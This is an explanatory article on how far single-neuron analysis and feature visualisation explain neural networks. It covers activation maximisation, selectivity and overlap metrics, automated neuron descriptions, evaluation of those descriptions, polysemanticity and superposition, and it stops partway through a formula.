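# How far single neurons and feature visualisation can explain a neural network

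## What are single-unit analysis and feature visualisation, and what are they supposed to show?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers used in that arithmetic, adjusting them until the outputs are right often enough. The developers end up with a system that works, but they don't know how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network in practical terms, as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to do something else useful with it, such as controlling it more precisely.

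Single-unit analysis and feature visualisation are two of the oldest approaches to explaining a neural network, and both start from its smallest parts. In single-unit analysis, a researcher picks one element of the network and works out what kind of input makes it respond. Feature visualisation addresses the same question by using an algorithm to generate an image that makes the element respond as strongly as possible. The results are easy to understand ("this one detects dog fur") and often come with a striking picture, but researchers have disagreed for years about how much they explain.

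### Units, layers and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list for the next. In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron produces each new number. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3. Inputs of 4 and 1 give a total of 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so the activation is 4. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 − 3 = −5, so the activation is 0.

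Many image networks use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights slides across the image and the network computes a weighted sum at each position. The results form a channel, or feature map, which shows where a certain pattern occurs and how strongly. Researchers usually treat a channel as one detector because the same weights produce every point in it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, note that "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel of a convolutional layer.

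Units can also be analysed in combination. If three units have activations 3, 0 and 5, weighting them by 0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives a combined value of 4. A weighted combination is called a direction, because the weights define an arrow in a space with one axis per unit. A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. In *Feature Visualization*, the article whose recipe became the standard one, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit, built an image for the sum, and got a black-and-white mosaic. Breaking a layer's activity down into parts means choosing a set of directions, called a basis. The individual units are the obvious basis, but there are infinitely many others.

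### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had been studying living cells one by one for decades. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat light and dark spots while recording from its visual cortex, but the neurons did not respond. After several hours on one cell, they slid another glass slide into the apparatus and the cell fired "like a machine gun", as Hubel later put it. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they worked out that the moving edge of the glass had cast a thin shadow on the eye. The cell responded to that shadow, but only when the shadow's angle fell within a narrow range.

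A cell's "preferred stimulus" is the input that excites it most, and *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) calls the search for it the canonical way to study a single neuron. Researchers later found cells that responded to far more complex things, including the actress Halle Berry, an example cited in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019). An artificial network seems even better suited to this kind of study because researchers can read every activation and weight and switch off any unit, which is very hard to do in a brain.

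The precedent from neuroscience was weaker than it looks, though. Barrett and colleagues point out that neurons with well-defined preferences are relatively uncommon in the brain. Neurons with ambiguous preferences often carry a lot of information about the task, especially when researchers analyse them as a population. Neuroscientists had concentrated on neurons with clear preferences partly because their instruments could record only a few cells at a time.

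### Collecting exemplars

The most direct way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of real images through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the images that activate it most. These images are the unit's exemplars, and researchers commonly keep the top nine.

Exemplars are real images, and a researcher can look further down the ranking to see what activates the unit moderately or hardly at all. But they are hard to interpret. If a unit's top image shows a bird on a branch, Nguyen and colleagues observe, nobody can tell whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The nine best images may all show just one of several kinds of input that would excite the unit, and the dataset may not contain an image that would settle the matter. Someone also has to decide how many exemplars to keep and what they have in common. *Visualizing Higher-Layer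 Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) raised this problem and introduced the alternative to exemplars.

### Building an image from noise

Instead of searching a dataset, Erhan and colleagues searched the space of all possible images. They called this method activation maximisation, and it later became known as feature visualisation. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let a(x) be the unit's activation when the network processes it. They looked for the x that makes a(x) largest among all images of a fixed overall magnitude, ‖x‖ = ρ. Without this limit, the activation could often rise indefinitely as pixel values grew more extreme.

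For a unit in the first layer, the image that activates it most can be calculated directly. Before any ReLU or similar function, the unit computes w·x + b, where x is the image, w is the unit's list of weights and b is its bias. Among images of magnitude ρ, this is largest at x = ρw/‖w‖, which is a scaled copy of the weights. Deeper units have no such formula because their response passes through several non-linear steps, so the image has to be found by search.

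Later versions usually replace the fixed magnitude with a penalty R(x), which is large for images that look unnatural. Nguyen and colleagues write the goal as

x* = arg max [ a(x) − R(x) ]

that is, the image with the best balance of high activation and low penalty. The search, called gradient ascent, then goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation.
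3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation is the one that training uses, except that the weights now stay frozen and the pixels change.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty: new x = x + ε₁·∂a/∂x − ε₂·∂R/∂x, where ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes.
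5. Repeat until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

The result could depend on the random starting image, since the search climbs to a nearby maximum, which may not be the highest. Erhan and colleagues tried nine starts per unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and on patches of natural scenes (12 × 12). To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same picture. They also tested each unit's picture on the other units in the layer, and the strong responses came mostly from the intended unit. On slightly larger patches (20 × 20), the search no longer settled on one picture, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were so simple.

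A synthetic image should separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. If a unit responds to birds, its exemplars may all contain branches because birds sit on branches. An image built only to raise the activation should not include a branch unless the branch itself helps. This is Olah and colleagues' main argument for the technique, and it explains why people wanted more from it than a clearer set of exemplars. Feature visualisation is meant to capture what Geirhos and colleagues describe as a unit's general sensitivity, whereas other interpretability methods identify which part of a particular photograph mattered.

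### Why the raw result looks like noise

On networks trained on photographs, the bare procedure fails by producing dense, fine-grained static. Nguyen and colleagues show an image built to activate a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The network labels it a bell pepper, but people see nothing recognisable in it.

Part of the explanation is that real photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible images. Training shapes a unit's behaviour on photographs, but gradient ascent can produce images unlike any used in training. The results are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The architecture also contributes, because many networks shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones. Olah and colleagues found that each such operation leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient,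 but said they did not fully understand the effect.

To get a recognisable picture, researchers restrict the search with regularisers. Olah and colleagues sort the common ones into three families. Frequency penalties discourage fine-grained variation, either through an explicit R(x) that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at each step. They also wash out real edges, because edges are fine-grained too. Transformation robustness means randomly shifting, rotating or resizing the image before each step, so a pattern survives only if it still activates the unit after these small changes. A learned prior is a second network, trained on real images, that turns a short code into a realistic picture. The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels. This gives the most lifelike images, but nobody can be sure which parts reflect the unit and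 which come from the second network.

Olah and colleagues ran their own recipe for 2,560 steps. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also represented the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, rescaled so that the fine ones did not dominate, and adjusted those waves. The images improved a great deal, but they were not certain whether using waves only sped up the search or also changed its result.

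So a feature visualisation reflects both the unit and the restrictions. An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that, because researchers keep the adjustments that make the images more intelligible to people, the images' intelligibility is not evidence that the network is intelligible. This objection seems right, but researchers can still use the images to form guesses and then check them. The worry is still current, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists bias from hand-designed regularisers among the problems it aims to fix.

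Researchers also use their own judgement when they choose among finished images. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain responses, and targets a brain region known to respond to faces. The run with the highest activation did not produce the most face-like image, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by eye.

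The procedure works equally well for any direction, since a(x) can be a weighted sum of units. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) applied it to a direction in an image classifier, found using a second model. The procedure turned random noise first into circles and then into golf balls.

### Three claims in one label

Olah and colleagues give an example of labelling a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. The basic procedure produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, favouring differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, only the texture of fur. The unit's exemplars were broadly consistent with this, though one was a spoon with fur-like colouring.

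Someone who now calls this unit "the fur detector" may be making any of three claims, and people often run them together.

The mildest claim is that the label describes what the unit responds to, meaning that fur raises its activation and other things do not. This is a prediction about inputs, so it can be tested with more inputs, chosen without regard to the label. The spoon is already weak evidence against it.

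A stronger claim is that the unit matters to the network's output. Pictures cannot establish this, because they show what activates the unit and not what the rest of the network does with its activation. Later layers may give the unit almost no weight, or other units may carry the same information. The usual test is ablation, which means fixing the unit's activation at a constant and measuring how much worse the network performs. The choice of constant matters, because a value the unit never normally takes could itself harm performance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared zero with the unit's average activation, found that the average harmed performance more, and used zero.

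The most ambitious claim is that units are the right parts to divide a network into, so that explanations of the units could be combined into an explanation of the whole. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as decomposing a system, describing the parts and then validating the descriptions. Starting by labelling units means choosing the decomposition before examining the network. Some units respond to several unrelated things, which led Olah and colleagues themselves to doubt that neurons are "the right semantic units". They also reported that random directions in a layer often look meaningful, though less often than single units do. Testing whether units are the right parts requires comparing them with some other basis.

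In most combinations, one of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a unit's label can be accurate even if the network doesn't need the unit, and a network can depend on a unit that is hard to label. Morcos and colleagues made the best-known criticism of both methods, based on ablation experiments. They found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor guide to how much removing the unit reduced the network's performance. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the optimal inputs for single units, "may be misleading". Their evidence is about how important units are to the network, and it does not show that any label was wrong. They also measured selectivity only for whole classes, which left open whether the result would hold for units selective for features such as texture.

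## Does a unit respond only to what its label says?

A unit labelled a "fur detector" may fail to respond to a lot of fur, or may respond to many things that aren't fur. The nine examples that activate it most strongly are a poor check for either problem, because they leave out the fur that didn't activate the unit and all of its weaker responses.

Hit rate and precision measure the two failures. Both count a unit as firing when its activation is above a chosen threshold. The hit rate is the share of inputs fitting the label that make the unit fire. Precision is the share of inputs making the unit fire that fit the label, and the rest are false alarms. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers the hit rate.

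### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues used a measure that needs no threshold. They took the average activation of a unit for each class of image, found the class with the highest average, and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for that favourite class and μ_rest is the average across all the other classes. If the averages are 6 and 2, the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. With activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the unit responds equally to every class on average, to 1, when only one class activates it at all. Morcos and colleagues adapted the formula from neuroscience and warned that it isn't a perfect measure of information, because a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score.

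A high index can mislead too. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 50 images each, and a unit has an activation of 10 on 30% of the images in one class and on 1% of all other images, and 0 otherwise. Its averages are 3 and 0.1, so the index is 2.9/3.1, or about 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. But the unit fires on 15 of the 50 images in that class and on about 500 of the 49,950 others, so its hit rate is 30% and its precision is about 3%. The index is high because it compares two averages and ignores how many images each one covers.

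Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) constructed more extreme cases in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. If a unit responds to a single image from a large class and to nothing else, the index is 1. If a unit responds strongly to everything but slightly more to one class, that class can fill all the top places in the ranking even though the index is only 0.06.

### Supposed object detectors in AlexNet

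Gale and colleagues then compared several measures on the same units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers ran the photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and examined 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

The measures gave very different results. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their 60 most activating images. The unit in that layer with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 among its top 100 images. Another unit is hard to label because it scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was the orangutan.

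Precision over the top images was the stricter measure, but it can also overstate how well a unit detects a class, because a large class can fill the top places even if most of its members activate the unit weakly or not at all. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same thing. One AlexNet unit meets this standard because 59 of its top 60 images are Monarch butterflies. But the set contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images gives a hit rate of 5%. The unit's activation was zero on 72 of the Monarchs.

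Lowering the threshold makes the unit fire on more Monarchs, but also on more other images. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the widest gap between the share of Monarchs that made the unit fire and the share of other images that did. At that threshold, they report, over 99% of the images that made the unit fire were not Monarchs. This figure is high partly because Monarchs made up fewer than one in 500 images. A unit that fired on every Monarch and on only 5% of the other images would still produce about 36,000 false alarms. A medical test for a rare disease can likewise produce mostly false alarms and still be useful.

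Another of their measures doesn't depend on choosing a compromise. They counted how many images of each unit's class ranked above the first image of any other class. For the best unit, also a Monarch unit, this was only 8% of the class. I think that is enough to reject "Monarch detector" as a description. Gale and colleagues suggest that such units respond to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. A label for the right feature might fit much better, but we can't find it by testing only ImageNet's classes.

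They also tested synthetic images. For each of 3,299 units they generated 100 images using a learned prior, and asked five or six people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for 59% of the output units, which training ties to named classes, but for only 4% and 3% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. Even when people agreed on a name for a hidden unit's images, it matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph only about a third of the time in one layer and a quarter in the other. For one unit, people saw dogs and the top photograph was a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Participants were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that reliably detected fur would have counted as uninterpretable. The low percentages therefore apply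 to objects, not to features in general.

### Scoring overlap with human labels

Whole-image classes are a crude standard for hidden units, which may respond to a wheel or a stripe. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a finer one. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which labels mark the location of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Their method labels a unit automatically:

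1. Run every image through the network and set a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that carry both the mark and the concept's label, and divide by the pixels that carry either. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
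4. Give the unit the name of its highest-scoring concept, as long as the score exceeds 0.04.

False alarms and missed pixels both lower the ratio, because both enlarge the denominator. But 0.04 is a low threshold. If a concept covers 1,000 pixels, the unit marks 500, and 100 pixels are in both sets, the score is 100/(1,000 + 500 − 100), or about 0.07. The unit counts as a detector even though it missed 90% of the concept and 80% of the pixels it marked were something else.

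*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Bau and colleagues never justified the cut-off, and that even their best examples reach an overlap of only about 30%. The low overlap is partly due to the design of the score. A unit may mark only 0.5% of positions, so if a concept covers 5% of the image area, even a unit whose marks all fell inside it would reach an overlap of only about 10%. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors in each network but left the ranking of networks stable. That is a reasonable defence of using the score to compare networks, which is how they mainly used it, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit detects buses.

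Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing human raters the 15 image patches that most activated a unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. For example, the automatic method labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had labelled "horizontal lines". Because the raters saw only the top patches, their approval was another judgement about precision and didn't show how often a unit failed to respond to its concept.

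Gale and colleagues tested some of these labels on new images. They took units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors in two networks from 2014, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from bus classes, through the networks. One of the best units, in VGG-16, had an average activation of 158 on buses and 15 on everything else. Its activation was above zero for 99% of the buses, but also for 49% of the other photographs, and 47 of its top 100 images were not buses. No unit did much better. In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, the unit with the highest overlap score for buses had no buses in its top 100.

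Some of these apparent errors may be correct responses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, and a response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm. I doubt that this explains a top 100 with no labelled buses when 300 were available. The fairest description of the better units is that they respond more to buses than to most other things, which is a real finding but a weaker one than "bus detector".

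### The same neuron in different texts

To interpret a neuron in a language model, researchers usually look at the sentences, or the words within them, that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They showed that a neuron's top sentences from one collection of text may suggest a clear meaning, while those from another collection suggest a different one. The neuron can therefore seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. Researchers who use only one collection would have no reason to look further.

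Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this illusion partly to the data, because any ordinary collection of text covers only a small share of the sentences that English allows, and partly to the geometry of BERT's representations. If similar sentences lie close together, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. The illusion also appeared for weighted combinations of neurons, so replacing single units with other directions doesn't remove it. Repeating the search on a different dataset takes little effort and would catch many of these cases.

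### Letting a model write the labels

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons of the kind researchers usually study, far too many to inspect by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the work with the much larger GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the details of the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and pick out the 20 that activate the neuron most.
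2. Give GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and ask for a short description.
3. Give a separate GPT-4 the description alone, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test text. This is called simulation.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Many neurons hardly ever fire on random text, so the researchers also computed a "top-and-random" score, using random texts plus the texts that activate the neuron most.

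OpenAI found that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, and most of these were "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 in one layer. When the OpenAI researchers searched the same layer for directions that would be easy to describe, the average rose to 0.718. They had adjusted those directions to raise that score, so the increase partly measures how well the search worked.

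OpenAI also said that the descriptions cover only a neuron's inputs. A neuron that fires on full stops would get the same description whether it made the model capitalise the next word or helped the model count sentences.

### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions drawn at random from the most successful ones, those scoring at least 0.8. To look for misses, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To look for false alarms, they searched a large body of text for things that made the neuron fire and checked whether the description covered them.

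On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their descriptions covered (the hit rate, in the terms used for image units), and the descriptions covered 50% of the text on which the neurons fired (the precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the description as predicting the neuron instead of the neuron as detecting the concept. The F1 score, a kind of average that is high only when both numbers are high, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real descriptions did carry information about their neurons.

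The individual errors are odd. A neuron described as responding to days of the week missed "Thursday" in one sentence and fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but missed "herself". It also fired on a sentence about a doorknob.

Descriptions with such high scores could often be wrong because each neuron's score came from only ten texts, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake will show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If that number occurs in one text in a thousand, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score. Across the 300 neurons, the original score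 was almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1), but all 300 came from the very top of the score range, where any relation would be hard to see.

Part of the difficulty is that vague descriptions are hard to prove wrong. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". One neuron's description was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts.

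Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the output in the way their descriptions implied. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with its activation for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They tried this on groups of neurons. Groups chosen using GPT-4's scores had about as much effect as groups chosen at random, except on tasks with numbers. Groups whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test sentences had a much larger effect. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. These results are strong evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against the descriptions as accounts of what neurons respond to, because one neuron among hundreds of thousands may have little effect even if its description is exactly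 right.

### Which scores deserve trust

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later noted that scoring descriptions by simulation favours ones that are too broad. If a neuron responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation. In EleutherAI's alternative, called detection, a language model judges which whole passages should activate the unit. The activating passages are drawn from every tenth of the activation range instead of just the top.

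*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) systematically compared 18 measures. It illustrates the problem with a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four possible descriptions score as follows, using the names given above for image units.

| Description | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
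| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" is too broad but has perfect precision, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect hit rates. Perhaps the most common test, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, is to ask people whether a description fits a unit's top images. This test measures only precision.

They turned this example into two checks. The missing-labels test randomly deleted half the labels of a neuron's correct concept, as if the description had been too narrow. The extra-labels test added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many. A sound measure should score the damaged labels lower, and they required this for more than 90% of neurons, both in real image and language models and in simulations. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall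 curve, which summarises the trade-off between the two error types across all thresholds. So IoU, the ratio that Network Dissection uses, is sound, even if its cut-off is low.

Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample of the data, but with top-and-random sampling it detected the extra labels for only about 60% of real neurons. Oversampling the strongest activations made correlation behave like precision, which is much the same weakness Huang and colleagues found using a different method. Oikarinen and colleagues also scored descriptions of neurons whose correct meaning was already known, such as the output units of a classifier. On a scale where 1 means that every correct description outscored every wrong one, ordinary correlation reached 0.88 and the top-and-random version 0.66.

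The 18 did not include the class selectivity index, but they did include its numerator, the difference between a neuron's average activation with the concept and without it. This difference failed the missing-labels test. The index should fail too, because a random half of a class has about the same average activation as the whole class, so removing half the labels barely changes either measure.

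Testing descriptions properly costs more because people have to label inputs from the whole range, not just the top few. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check every image for one description would cost about $600. Their online raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, so for a concept present in one image in a thousand, a single rater would wrongly mark about 130 images for every genuine one. They reduced the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720 by using a cheap model to choose the most informative images and combining the ratings statistically. The version presented at a computer-vision conference, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), uses three raters and 180 images per neuron, with an expected average error of 20% to 25% in the estimated correlations, which is accurate enough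 to compare methods but still rough for any one neuron.

The best descriptions in the study were weighted sums of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Two of the researchers had developed this method earlier, though the comparison used outside raters. The method's success suggests that a single phrase is often the wrong form for a label.

### Several meanings for one neuron

A unit that responds to several things people regard as unrelated is called polysemantic. One explanation is that networks store more features than they have units. No single phrase can describe such a unit well. If a neuron fires on dogs and on cars, the label "dogs" leaves out the cars, and any phrase broad enough to cover both also covers many things the neuron doesn't respond to.

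Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *NeuronScope* by giving each neuron several descriptions. Their system starts with text that strongly activates the neuron and has a language model list every pattern it can find. It then splits the list into simple statements, groups those with similar meanings, and takes one from each group as a separate meaning. Finally, it revises each description in up to five rounds, generating eight candidates per round and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text.

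Liu and colleagues applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models released in 2024 and 2025. They found between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer.

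Liu and colleagues mainly compared their system with a version that lacked the rewriting step. Both versions split each neuron into several meanings, so the improvement is evidence for rewriting but not for splitting. They also chose the neurons that fired most often, which may have more meanings than a typical neuron. They defined each neuron's behaviour by the text that activates it strongly, which leaves out weaker responses.

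The count of meanings also looks inflated. An older method had described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, including Rolla, Pullman and Stillwater, many of them in connection with a university. *NeuronScope* produced three descriptions of the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the name of any populated place in the world. These are one idea at three levels of generality, and the broadest is the kind of description that the extra-labels test should expose. For another neuron, the first draft mentioned words like "calculate" and "compute". None of the six final descriptions did, and three of them concerned comments in computer code or the symbol that marks them. Liu and colleagues set their descriptions beside the older ones for several neurons but did not score the two sets against each other, so it is unclear whether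 the longer lists predict a neuron's behaviour better than a good single phrase.

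## Why does one unit respond to unrelated things?

Some units respond to several things with nothing obvious in common, so no single label fits them. In ResNet50, an image classifier, one unit near the output responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Dreyer and colleagues reported both in 2024, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites them as typical. Language models have such units too. In a small language model, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, according to the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

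How common these polysemantic units are depends heavily on how researchers count them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated for more than one class of text. On IMDB, a set of film reviews sorted into positive and negative, the two classes shared over 60% of these neurons. But two random selections of 30% would share 30% by chance, and a neuron that responds to talk about actors would count as polysemantic because both kinds of review mention actors. Standard scores for language models have a similar weakness, since they can flag a neuron that fires on both senses of "bank" when it may just be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested these scores on words with several senses. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron, the two inputs shared a word form and did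 not express different concepts.

A unit that responds to both lipstick and wild boars is harder to explain. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1986 discussion of the idea of spreading a concept over several units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn superposition during training, and worked out when it is beneficial.

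### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, but the rest of the network needs information about three features: fur, wheels and lettering. At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so the best the layer can do is space the three features' directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this arrangement as an example, and Elhage and colleagues found similar triangular arrangements in their trained networks.

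Suppose fur adds 0.5 to unit A and 0.87 (√3/2, rounded) to unit B, wheels add 0.5 and −0.87, and lettering adds −1 and 0. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's own pair of numbers and adds the results. If the image contains only fur, the readout for fur is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1. The readout for wheels is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the one for lettering is also −0.5. A ReLU then replaces the negative numbers with zero, which leaves the correct readouts of 1 for fur and 0 for wheels and lettering.

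| Present in the image | Unit A | Unit B | Readouts for fur, wheels, lettering | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| wheels | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| lettering | −1 | 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| fur and wheels | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The drawback is that the features interfere with each other. When two are present, the later layer reads each at half strength. When all three are present, their contributions cancel, so later layers cannot distinguish the image from one with none of these features.

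Someone who studies the units one at a time would find no clean label for either. Unit A responds equally to fur and to wheels, so its exemplars would be a mixture of animals and cars, and the input that activates it most would be a furry car. Only fur raises unit B's activation, but wheels lower it, and an image with both leaves it at zero, so "fur detector" would be a poor label. Together, however, the two units perfectly record any one feature.

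The arrangement is worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each is present in 1% of images, independently of the others. The squared error, summed over the three readouts, then averages about 0.00015 per image. Giving fur and wheels a unit each and always guessing 0.01 for lettering results in an average error of 0.0099, about 65 times as large. Superposition has the lower error as long as each feature is present in fewer than a third of the images, and most features that people can name are far rarer than that.

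### What small networks learn

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to do this kind of compression without telling them how. The network receives a list x of feature values, squeezes it into a smaller number of units, h = Wx, and tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a list of biases. Each feature is zero with probability S, known as the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers gave each feature.

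A network with two units kept more of its five features as the features became sparser. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU kept only as many features as they had units, whatever the sparsity.

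The mathematics shows why the ReLU matters. For inputs with a single feature present at full strength, the error is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

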